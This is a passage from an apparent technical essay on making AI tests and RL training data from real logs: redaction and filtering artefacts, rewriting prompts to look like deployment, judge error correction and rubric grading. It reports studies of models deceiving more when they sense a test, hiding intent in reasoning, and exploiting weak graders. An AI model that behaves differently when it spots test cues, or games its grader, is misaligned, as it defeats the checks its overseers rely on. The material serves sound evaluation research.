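Placeholders are the easiest sign to spot, because few people type "Send the quote to [PERSON 1]". They look strangest where the filter has made a mistake. In one tutoring message that Zhou and colleagues examined, the answer to 9351 / 7 appeared as 1335 followed by a placeholder for a driver's licence, apparently because the filter mistook the decimals for a licence number. Language models can make such mistakes too. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) tests for them with pairs of sentences where the same digits are a card number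 in one and a count of pen strokes in the other.

Placeholders can also change what a model does. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's technical-support assistant, which consults old support tickets. After its developers masked the private details in those tickets, the assistant wrote templates with blanks instead of copying an earlier customer's details into its answers. That improved the assistant, but the same masking would spoil a privacy test that replays old conversations. A model can't leak a customer's number from a conversation that no longer contains it, so it would look safer than it is.

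Surrogates are less noticeable, but they have to match everything around them. If Priya becomes Anita, a link that still ends in priya-nair-quote.pdf reveals the change. Each added surrogate makes a mismatch more likely. If a conversation had five surrogates, each with an independent 90% chance of fitting its surroundings, all five would fit about 59% of the time.

Some signs appear only across many tasks. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that a small language model writing surrogates for personal information used only ten different English names for people, while a standard tool draws from lists of a thousand or more. Nobody would notice this in one conversation, but the same ten names would recur throughout a training set of thousands.

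Paraphrase removes typos, unfinished sentences and irrelevant detail. A paraphrased request such as "Please send the quotation to the new buyer, not her predecessor" is tidier than most of what people type to an assistant. It may also be an easier task, because the model no longer has to filter out irrelevant details, such as a mention of someone's sick leave.

A developer may also insert a problem into a real conversation, such as a last message in which Keller asks the assistant to hide an unpaid invoice from her firm's auditor. If her earlier messages are short and hurried and this one carefully explains her motive, the change of voice suggests that the message was inserted. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) found that continuing real coding sessions into new scenarios largely preserved their realism with three recent coding models. This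 is somewhat encouraging, but those scenarios concern agents that do more than the user asked, which is closer to everyday work than a request to deceive an auditor.

### How easily can a model spot the changes?

Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub (2023), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data*, trained a small language model to distinguish original news articles from copies in which surrogates replaced the names of people, places and organisations. The model's F-score combines how many altered articles it found with how often it was right when it flagged one. The researchers also measured how many names each replacement method missed, using a separate collection.

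| Replacement method | Names missed | Detection F-score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name recognition with spaCy | 27% | 98 |
| Name recognition with FLAIR | 10% | 97 |
| GPT-3 to find names, ChatGPT to replace them | 36% | 75 |

The language models' surrogates were much harder to detect. Yermilov and colleagues think this is because those surrogates fit the context better, whereas random replacement produces oddities such as a US president called John Smith. The language models also left more names unchanged, but that can't be the main reason, since spaCy missed almost as many and the classifier still detected nearly all the articles processed with spaCy.

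News is an unusually hard case for surrogates because its people and places are famous. Few readers could tell that "Anita" had replaced the real name of a buyer at a bakery. The classifier was also trained on thousands of labelled examples, so its results show whether a difference exists, not whether a model would detect it unprompted.

Serenari and Lee (2025), in *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services*, tested whether redacting real ChatGPT prompts leaves signs in the replies. They replaced private details in each prompt, obtained a reply, put the real details back and trained a classifier to recognise replies that had gone through this process. The classifier scored 60% for ordinary Presidio masking and 51%, close to guessing, when each placeholder had an identifier that allowed the original to be restored. However, a judge model gave the replies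 in the second case an average of 7.29 out of 10, compared with 9.32 for replies to unaltered prompts. Redaction can therefore make a model's replies worse without leaving recognisable signs in them.

The damage doesn't always shift scores in the same direction, which makes it hard to correct for. In *CIPHER*, Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B the same questions about two versions of consumer complaints, hospital discharge notes and police reports. One version was redacted, and the other had the gaps filled, mostly with surrogates. Across 21 combinations of method and subject, filling the gaps raised the score in 12, lowered it in eight and left one unchanged. The average score for consumer complaints fell by 5.5 points, possibly because the added names were a distraction.

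### What filtering does to the whole set

Filtering can leave every message exactly as the user wrote it and still make the set unlike real use. Developers who train with RL usually drop tasks on which all attempts succeed or all fail, because such tasks teach the model nothing. Suppose requests of kind $k$ make up a share $a_k$ of the log and the model succeeds at them with probability $s_k$. With eight attempts per task, their share after filtering is

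$$b_k=\frac{a_k m_k}{\sum_j a_j m_j},\qquad m_k=1-s_k^8-(1-s_k)^8$$

where $m_k$ is the chance of a mixed result. The table applies this to an invented log. Its last column shows a stricter filter that keeps only tasks with two to four successes in eight.

| Kind of request | Success rate | Share of log | After dropping uniform results | After the stricter filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick question or fix | 98% | 60% | 21% | 0% |
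| Larger change | 50% | 30% | 71% | 97% |
| Long project | 5% | 10% | 8% | 3% |

Even one natural-looking request now gives some evidence of whether it came from live traffic or a filtered set. If live traffic and the mildly filtered set are equally likely sources before the request is read, a request for a larger change has a 70% chance of coming from the filtered set, and a quick question has a 26% chance. Under the stricter filter, a quick question almost certainly comes from a live user.

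Published training recipes use filters like these. *QUBRIC* (2026) keeps tasks with success rates between 20% and 50%. *VeriGraph* (2026) keeps those between 10% and 80%, and also favours long analyses of several documents over short questions about one table. *AgentOmnia* (2026) discards prompts below a minimum length, so it could remove a request such as "fix D14" before anyone measures its difficulty. In *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), the filter often skipped easy mathematics prompts that involved simple calculations or routine uses of formulas. A similar filter applied to an office assistant's data would skip much of what people ask for every day.

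Filtering for tasks a model solves only some of the time can make a set harder or easier, depending on the model and the original tasks. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) measured the shift with a small model on difficult mathematics problems. When the filter targeted a 50% success rate, predicted success averaged 46.8% for the chosen prompts and 41.9% for the candidates, so the filter chose easier problems. When it targeted 25%, the averages were 28.7% and 35.9%, so it chose harder ones. In ordinary chat traffic, where a current model handles most requests, a 50% target would make the set harder. The selection also changes as the model improves.

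Test scores may not show how much a filter has removed. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared difficulty labels from five training runs on 1,023 prompts. All five runs flagged 218 of the prompts, but 404 were flagged by at least one run. Filtering out the 404 removed 27.6% of the usable training signal, compared with 5.0% for the 218, but did not necessarily change accuracy on new problems much. *QUBRIC* also found fairly small differences between success-rate bands on most of its tests, although the bands contained different amounts of data. Neither paper compares its filtered tasks with live traffic, so a developer would have to make that comparison separately.

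### Rewriting tests to look like real use

Rewriting might also remove tells. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried this on 371 role-play prompts that were not written to look real. They scored each prompt with a probe that uses the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to separate tests from deployment, taken from *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each prompt that were more conversational, and the researchers kept the one that the probe scored as most like deployment, or the original if none scored higher.

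The average score rose by 30%, and the share of prompts above the threshold for looking like deployment rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Random changes to the wording left that share almost unchanged, at 15.1%. The method therefore makes prompts look more like deployment, but the probe still classified nearly three-quarters of the rewritten prompts as tests.

Xiong and colleagues then gave both versions to six models. On average, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. Deception fell by 39 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 29 for Claude Opus 4.1, but the 3-point drop for the small GPT-OSS 20B was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that models are more likely to deceive when they perceive a test.

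The printed examples suggest a simpler explanation, which is that rewriting changed the task. One original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads false rumours about a colleague and asks for the character's next line. In the rewrite, a user who is competing with this colleague asks how to reinforce a bad impression of her. The model is now advising a real person instead of playing a liar, which is a good reason for its answer to change even if test awareness plays no part. Answers to the random rewrites could have helped to separate these explanations, but Xiong and colleagues report only the probe scores for those rewrites. The experiment is better evidence that rewriting can change the task than that it reveals a model's true behaviour.

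In 2026 another group of researchers used base models (language models without assistant training) to write new, realistic user messages. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 briefly describe opening messages from WildChat, then trained two models to turn the descriptions back into the original messages, one on 200,000 pairs and the other on 20,000. A third model, Llama 3.1 405B, was only given examples in its prompt. A judge, Claude Opus 4.5, mistook all three models' messages for real ones much more often than it did messages that Haiku wrote when asked to be realistic. The three models did worse on requests to coding agents, which were unlike their training data.

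The researchers then let the auditor in Petri, the tool for simulated audits, use the third generator in ten audits for each of five scenarios that tested whether the model told users what they wanted to hear. The generator raised the realism win rate of the opening message from 23% to 47%, but didn't improve that of the whole transcript. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but still often cited harmful subject matter and a story that developed too neatly. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it also cited harmful subject matter, but rarely a neat story. A neat story is therefore the better clue that a conversation is simulated, and more natural wording doesn't hide it.

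Sonnet 4.5 was the judge for these win rates, and Menon found that its choices depend heavily on presentation order. The 47% figure is therefore less reliable than the evidence that the opening messages improved.

A developer could use such a generator to paraphrase logs, since the description can omit private details. But the generator needs real messages, as training data or as examples in its prompt, and might reproduce parts of them. A replay has the advantage over Petri of keeping the untidy order of a real conversation, but loses it if a model writes the rest of the conversation.

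### What OpenAI's comparison shows about redaction

GPT-5.2 classed 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests. This is good evidence that replaying a conversation adds few signs of a test, but it can't show whether de-identification adds any. Williams and colleagues state that software removed account-linked identifiers and identifying information before any use of the data in their evaluations, so the "real" conversations that GPT-5.2 read were de-identified too. If redaction made both groups look more like tests, the two rates could rise together and still match. Temporary chats and conversations with attachments were also excluded from both groups, so the comparison can't show the effect of that filtering either.

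About 95% of conversations didn't look like tests to this judge, which limits how much any marks left by de-identification could have raised the overall rates. But the effect on redacted conversations could still be large, because many chats contain nothing private to remove. Suppose 10% of the conversations contained a visible redaction and the judge flagged half of those because of it. That would account for 5 percentage points of each rate, or almost all of it, and a redacted conversation would be a poor substitute for an untouched one. Williams and colleagues don't report how many conversations had redactions, or whether the software left placeholders, surrogates or gaps.

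Their two measures based on GPT-5.2's reasoning are a slightly better check. The model reasoned about the user's original text in live use and about the cleaned version in replays. It expressed suspicion and thought about oversight less often in the replays, so there is no sign that redaction prompted either. This is weak evidence, because the replay software also differed and a model can notice a placeholder without mentioning it.

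The misbehaviour rates have the same mixture of causes. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's live replies with its replies when the same traffic was replayed. Any effect of redaction on its behaviour would have been part of what they called environment error, and the published results don't separate it from the effects of different software and tools. OpenAI's test with simulated coding tools can't isolate the effect of redaction either, because the discriminator was given two endings to the same prefix, and any marks in the prefix were identical for both.

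### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A developer could measure the effect directly by preparing the same conversations in four versions: untouched, with placeholders, with surrogates and paraphrased. One model would answer every version in the same replay environment. Let $s_{iv}$ be 1 if a judge classes version $v$ of conversation $i$ as a test and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of that version is then

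$$\Delta_v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_{iv}-s_{i,\text{raw}}\right)$$

The developer should calculate the same difference for each kind of misbehaviour, because a mark can change what a model does without making it suspicious.

For a realism win rate, the judge should compare each version with an untouched live conversation from a different user. Comparing an altered message with its original would make detection too easy, because a deployed model never sees the two side by side. The two conversations should involve similar stakes, and the judge should see them in both orders, to avoid the problems that Kissane et al. and Menon found. As a check on the method, untouched conversations should win about 50% of the time against other untouched conversations.

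Most of the sampled conversations should contain private details, because otherwise most of the placeholder and surrogate versions will be identical to the originals. If the judge flagged 5% of the untouched conversations and 6% of those with placeholders, two separate samples of about 8,000 conversations each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same conversations in every version should reduce the number needed.

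The developer could find out which marks matter by using a method from *Do models know when they are being evaluated*. A model labels each conversation for features such as a placeholder, a date that doesn't fit or unusually clean prose. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature adds to the judge's stated probability that the conversation is a test.

The untouched version contains the information that de-identification is meant to remove, so the developer would need suitable permission and would have to run the whole comparison inside the system that already stores the logs. Models would do the judging, only totals would leave the system, and the developer would delete the working copies afterwards. OpenAI would also have to make an exception to its practice of removing identifiers before any evaluation. No published study appears to compare all four versions. The closest is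 the test on news articles by Yermilov and colleagues, which had no paraphrased version and didn't measure how an assistant's behaviour changed.

### When training rewards only marked tasks

A tell can distort a test, and in training the model may also learn to respond to it. Suppose every RL task with an email tool contains placeholders, and the grader rewards the model for checking the recipient before sending. A model that always checks gets the same reward as one that checks only when it sees a placeholder. Training therefore doesn't favor always checking, although only a model that always checks would help Keller.

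Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with marks left by de-identification. It may often not happen, because checking recipients is a simple general habit and learning an exception to it would not change the model's reward. The risk is greater in a mixed training set where tasks with placeholders have strict graders and tasks without them have lenient ones. The placeholder then predicts which behaviour will be rewarded, and the model can earn more reward by using it. A shortcut learned on the unmarked tasks would then persist in live use.

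To check whether a new model's gains depend on marks left by redaction, filtering or paraphrase, a developer can test the old and new models on the same tasks with and without the marks. If scores rise from 60% to 80% on marked tasks but only from 62% to 70% on unmarked ones, 12 of the 20 points gained depend on the marks. Contractors can write the unmarked versions with invented names, which avoids using private data.

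Selection could have a similar effect. A model trained only on long, difficult jobs may treat a quick question as the start of another long job, and search ten files before giving Keller a one-line formula. Keeping some easy tasks in the set helps to measure such habits, but the model learns little from those tasks under GRPO if every attempt gets full marks. It would learn more if the grader also penalised unnecessary steps.

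### Remedies and their costs

Minimal edits keep the user's wording except where a change is necessary. Serenari and Lee had people label 1,195 named details in 866 real prompts and decide which ones affected the answer. They found that 61% of people's names could be changed without affecting the answer, but only 8% of cities and countries could. Replacing names and leaving most places alone would therefore preserve many tasks, but it protects privacy less. Their selective method missed 8% of the details it was supposed to replace, compared with 3% for a method meant to replace everything. It also deliberately keeps details that affect the answer, which made up 748 of the 1,195.

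Consistent surrogates take more engineering work because every file, link and tool result needs the same replacements. Drawing names from a large list avoids the ten repeated names, but a randomly chosen name may not suit the surrounding text. A language model can choose names that fit better, with a program limiting how often each one appears.

In an adversarial check, one model looks for signs that a text was altered and another revises the text until those signs are hard to find. Critique refinement works roughly this way in simulated audits. It made the audits more realistic, but Ahlqvist and colleagues had to extend an ordinary audit from 30 turns to 235 to match its cost. The revisions can also drift away from the purpose of the test. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took that purpose into account, compared with 49% of Claude Opus 4.8's. When the text comes from a private log, the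 developer would also have to repeat the privacy check after every revision, because more specific details often look more realistic and a revision may add them.

The remaining option is to put the same marks in live traffic. *SurrogateShield* replaces private details with surrogates before a request reaches the model and restores the originals in the reply. In its example, Sarah Chen of Tempe, Arizona, asks for a letter to her landlord, and the model receives a request from Ashley Wise of Springfield, Washington. If a developer used the same filter for live requests and test tasks, a surrogate would no longer distinguish them. But every live request would need extra processing, and mistakes would reach users. The model might give Chen a notice period that applies in Washington, and restoring her address afterwards wouldn't correct it.

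Telling the model that it is in deployment is easier, but doesn't work well. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated when the system prompt described a deployment.

A private test that uses consistent surrogates should also keep the user's typos and digressions. For training, the developer can mix methods, using surrogates in some tasks, light rewrites in others and requests invented by contractors in the rest. Each method still leaves marks, but no single mark then predicts the reward if the graders are equally strict across all the tasks.

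## Scoring tasks that have no known right answer

A task can look exactly like live use and still be useless if the grader scores it badly. Maria Keller's broken formula is easy to grade because a program can recalculate the total. Suppose she instead asks the assistant for a note to the firm's owner explaining why first-quarter sales fell, without saying how long it should be or whether the owner already knows that a big customer left. Several quite different notes would serve her well. Whether the note worked depends on what the owner did after reading it, which the log doesn't record.

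Programmers' requests are often just as open-ended. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a task in CursorBench that consists of an error trace and the word "fix". According to Jain, public coding tests either reject valid solutions that their writers didn't expect or add requirements that no user stated. Extra requirements make a task easier to score but remove the vagueness that made it realistic.

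### Rubrics for individual tasks

A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a grader scores a response. Lin and colleagues used an early form in WildBench (2024), a test built from difficult WildChat prompts, in which the judge model worked from a checklist for each task. In 2025 several groups began using such lists as rewards in RL, for subjects such as medicine and science. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical calculation. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes something to avoid. The grader sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion is true of the response and to 0 if it isn't. The reward is

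$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here is an invented rubric for Keller's note, applied to two attempts.

| Criterion | Weight | Note A | Note B |
|---|---:|---|---|
| States the correct total | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Names the product that fell most | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Stays under 150 words | 1 | No | Yes |
| Gives a cause that the workbook doesn't support | −3 | No | Yes |
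| Reward | | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If the last weight were −1, both notes would score 0.875, and training would not favor the honest note over the short one. Under the original weights, an empty note would score 0.4 because it is short and contains no invented details.

Good rubrics take work to write. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test with 5,000 medical conversations, but few developers could pay experts to do this for a large log. Developers can have a model write the rubrics instead, and the rubrics then depend on a guess about what Keller wanted.

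Rubrics help mainly because narrow questions are easier to grade. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, a model judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 runs.

A rubric covers only what its writer thought of. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its built-in judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 computer-generated test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, and recorded 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes led to a failed test, because the company's pass/fail check reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In one batch of 100 conversations, this check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The conversations contained more awkward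 situations than ordinary traffic would, so the check might do better on live orders. Still, the judge had recorded many of the faults, and a better rubric connected to the pass/fail check could have used that information.

### Comparisons between two answers

A judge can rate each answer as a whole without a rubric, but such ratings are unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a test in which 12 judge models each rated the same responses ten times. At least 20% of the ratings differed from that judge's most frequent rating, and ties were common.

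Asking the judge which of two answers is better avoids most ties. The developer should show each pair in both orders, for the same reason as with the realism win rate, and can then combine the results with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$, and the probability that model $a$ beats model $b$ is

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_a-\beta_b)}}$$

The odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If $a$ beats $b$ two times out of three, and $b$ beats $c$ just as often, the model predicts that $a$ will beat $c$ four times out of five. A developer can therefore rank many models without comparing every pair on every task.

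Winning a pairwise comparison shows only that one answer was better than the other. If both notes to the owner invent a cause, one of them still wins. Pairwise judgement therefore works for choosing between two models, but it can't show how often either one misleads its users.

### Work that the user kept

Some logged requests led to finished work that the user accepted. Cursor finds these with Cursor Blame, a tool that traces code a developer has committed (saved to the project's history) back to the agent request that produced it. According to Jain, this gives CursorBench a real request paired with a solution. Since a different solution might be just as good, Cursor uses agents as graders. It also refreshes the tasks every few months.

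Accepted work is better evidence of what the user wanted than a rubric writer's guess. It isn't proof of quality, because a developer in a hurry may commit buggy code. A grader that relies too heavily on accepted work as a reference will also favour answers that resemble the older agent's.

The method also selects for requests that an agent has already handled successfully. Suppose half the requests in a log are small and half are large, and users keep the result for 80% of the small ones but only 20% of the large ones. Small requests would then make up 80% of the tasks. A new model could improve most on the requests the old agent failed on, but those are the least likely to have a reference solution.

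Many requests don't lead to a commit. Epoch AI lists planning, code review and understanding a codebase among CursorBench's task types, so Cursor presumably needs references other than commits for some of these. Cursor also runs controlled experiments on live traffic. According to Jain, these catch cases where a grader approves the output but developers find it worse to work with.

### Facts that the records can settle

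Parts of an open-ended answer can often be checked exactly. If Keller's note says that sales fell by 12%, a program can check that figure against the workbook. If an agent says that it ran the tests, a program can check the log. Calculator hacking also leaves a record, since the browser call contains a sum instead of a search.

Such checks can give very different results from an overall impression. *GAUGE* (2026) covers customer-service agents talking to simulated users. In its airline tasks, a program can check whether the agent succeeded. A model judge without access to the tool calls or the task rated 523 conversations as satisfactory, but the agent had failed in 325 of them. Judges given the policy the agent had to follow tracked success much better.

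Exact checks can't determine whether a note is tactful or whether it leaves out the main point. If a developer scores only what a program can check, the model isn't rewarded for doing the rest well. It makes sense to check the facts by program and use a rubric or a comparison for everything else. The program also has to check the facts against real records. In a replay with simulated tools, it may only be checking the model's claim against a result that another model generated.

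### How often model judges agree with people

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how well model judges agree with users on real requests. People uploaded their own data and questions, two models each produced a full analysis, and the user picked the better one without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers collected 2,038 votes from 779 users and gave 500 of the comparisons to three model judges. Each judge agreed with the user 66% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The judges' rankings of the 12 models also differed from the users' rankings, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.64.

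Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users picked the more correct report in 40.5% of these, and the judges in 68% to 78%. The judges themselves decided which report was more correct, so their higher rate is partly circular. But it is quite plausible that users skim a report and miss a statistical mistake.

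People often disagree with one another, so an agreement rate of 67% may not be as poor as it sounds. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators judged which of two conversations the user would find more satisfying. Excluding ties, they agreed with one another 65.1% of the time and with two model judges 76.3% of the time.

The result also depends on which people a researcher asks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 news summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they weren't answering at random. The experts had seen each other's scores before their second round, so the two groups also followed different procedures. For a task built from production data, the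 most relevant rater is the user who made the request, but that user is rarely available to grade a new model's answer.

Even a model judge that closely matches human ratings may not measure whether the agent completed its task. In another part of *GAUGE*, two model judges matched human satisfaction ratings almost as closely as the human raters matched one another's. Yet the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that people rated as satisfactory.

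The choice of grader can affect a measured rate of misbehaviour more than the choice of model being graded. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three models to check responses from two public collections for inappropriate agreement with the user. The three graders flagged 42.1%, 32.2% and 30.6% of the responses, though they agreed on whether the problem was more common in the responses people had preferred or in those they had rejected. A developer who changed graders between a forecast and the live check could therefore report a large improvement when the model's behaviour had not changed.

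Model rankings can change less than the measured rates when a different judge is used. When Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models and then switched the judge to OpenAI's older o3, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. Both judges came from OpenAI, though, so this check can't rule out that both favoured OpenAI's models.

### Grading without the model's reasoning

Some misbehaviour is hard to define without knowing the model's reasoning. OpenAI's category of fabricated facts, for example, covers statements that a model presents as true although its chain of thought indicates otherwise. A grader that sees only the answer can spot a false statement but can't tell whether it was a lie or a mistake. Tool calls can partly make up for the missing reasoning, for example by showing that the model never ran a search it claimed to have run.

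In the WildChat study by Williams and colleagues, error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without the reasoning, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The test covered only a few behaviours and three models, so it could easily have missed a real effect. WildChat's age also adds errors, which might hide or partly cancel the grader's. Leaving out the reasoning could increase error more on recent traffic, where the prompts are a better match and more of the remaining error comes from grading.

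Seeing a model's reasoning helps a grader only while that reasoning is informative. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intent. A grader that relies on the model admitting its lies in the chain of thought would then report fewer lies, even if the model lied just as often.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

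If a developer knows how often a grader makes mistakes, it can correct the measured rate. Let $\pi$ be the true rate of a behaviour. The grader's sensitivity $s$ is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of harmless replies it flags. The measured rate $m$ combines real cases and false alarms:

$$m=s\pi+f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

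Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for model judges.

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 30 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 90% of cases and raises 20 false alarms per 100,000 harmless replies. It flags about 47 replies per 100,000: 27 real cases and 20 false alarms. If the true rate doubles to 60, it flags about 74: 54 real cases and 20 false alarms.

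The doubling therefore looks like a rise of only 57%. With this grader, a true rise of 80% would appear as 46%, below the 1.5-fold change that Williams and colleagues used to identify large changes. False alarms matter most for the rarest behaviours, but a low measured rate also limits how many false alarms there can be. GPT-5.4's lowest live rate was 2.2 per 100,000, so that grader can't have raised more than about 2.2 false alarms per 100,000 harmless replies.

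The developer has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from replies that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate how many labels this takes. In one of their examples, the grader approves 30% of all answers and 90% of the correct ones, and rejects 70% of the incorrect ones. About 200 labels give a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Their method still works if the labelled set has a larger share of failures than real use, so the developer can deliberately collect extra failures.

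An interval that wide is no use for measuring a behaviour that occurs 30 times in 100,000 replies. Even with 1,000 labelled harmless replies, uncertainty about the false-positive rate alone would give the estimate in the example above a standard error of about 50 per 100,000, which is more than the true rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the same limit with real data. GPT-5.4 wrongly judged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs of comments to be similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The correction is invalid for measured rates below 3.2%, or 3,200 per 100,000, which is about ten times the highest live rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 study.

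For rare behaviours, it takes much less work to have people read everything the grader flags, if the users' permissions allow it. In a sample of 200,000 replies, the grader above would flag about 94, and readers would find that 54 of them were real cases. Dividing 54 by the grader's 90% sensitivity gives 60 cases, or 30 per 100,000 replies.

The missed cases are much harder to find. Six would remain among some 199,900 unflagged replies, so a person reading at random would find one in about every 33,000. The developer can plant known cases to see how many the grader catches, or have people read the replies that a more easily triggered grader flags. Planted cases may be more obvious than real ones, which would make the grader look more sensitive than it is.

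No correction can recover the true rate from a grader that flags nothing. When $m$ is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is. This happened with Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent, where the grader flagged nothing despite 23 confirmed defects.

Using the same correction for a new model also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on its replies, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. Suppose the true rate doubles from 30 to 60 per 100,000, but the new model writes more smoothly and the grader now catches only 60% of cases. The grader flags 56 per 100,000, which the old correction turns into 40, so the developer would see a rise of a third instead of a doubling.

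### Why training is harder on a grader than testing

A grader is most likely to become less accurate on a new model when it was used to train that model. In a test, a grading error that affects one answer in 1,000 changes a model's score by at most 0.1 percentage points. In an RL run with 10,000 tasks and 16 attempts at each, the same error occurs about 160 times in a single pass, and the model gets a reward each time.

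GRPO treats a mistaken reward the same as a deserved one. If all eight attempts at Keller's note are bad but one gets full marks by mistake, that attempt has an advantage of about +2.65, just as a real success would. Training makes similar answers more likely, so the grader makes the same mistake more often, and the error rate the developer measured before training soon no longer applies. The model doesn't have to understand the grader for this to happen. It only has to try many answers and repeat those that score well.

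*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the usual results of reward hacking. It also introduces a testbed that adds a known bias to the grader so researchers can observe how a model learns to exploit it during training.

### A measured case of exploitation

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions, using rubrics to grade its answers. The questions came from public datasets, so the results are evidence about graders, not about production data. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, which was cheap but fairly inaccurate. Others used the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria.

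Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it. With the weak grader, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

Some of the rise could occur simply because, once a model has made the easy improvements, fewer new credits are real and mistakes make up a larger share of them. But the model trained with the weak grader also got worse on HealthBench, which was not used in training. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while nothing in the weak grader's scores indicated that training should stop.

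The graders made ordinary mistakes: they gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

The rubrics were also flawed, so a better grader didn't solve every problem. In medicine, when the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the answer from the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

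Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to add material to its answers. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The explanation fits the results well, but they didn't test it by changing the weights, and they ran each set-up only once. Rubrics for logged requests could have the same problem.

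### Held-out graders, better rubrics and human audits

A stronger training grader is the most direct remedy, but it has to score every attempt, which is expensive. Using the stronger grader only as a check costs less. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the model's answers to separate test questions every 20 steps, once with the training grader and once with a stronger model from another company. A constant difference between the two scores may just mean that one grader is more lenient. If the gap widens, the model is probably learning to exploit the training grader. If the stronger grader influences the rewards, the model will start to exploit it too.

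Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require another grader. They had the model answer with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. It can show when to stop training, but it measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect a bad rubric.

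Criteria for things to avoid can fix some flaws, and developers can add more as new tricks appear. In Keller's case, they might penalise a note that includes praise for its own accuracy. Somebody has to notice the trick first, which is a reason for people to read a sample of the highest-scoring answers, where undeserved rewards are concentrated, as well as a random sample.

Human audits miss defects as well. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently look for defects in 80 conversations. Between them, the annotators flagged 16 conversations, but only eight of those were flagged by both. A single annotator's judgments are therefore a weak standard for validating a grader, particularly for faults that become clear only by comparing one turn with another.

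### Dropping tasks on which graders disagree

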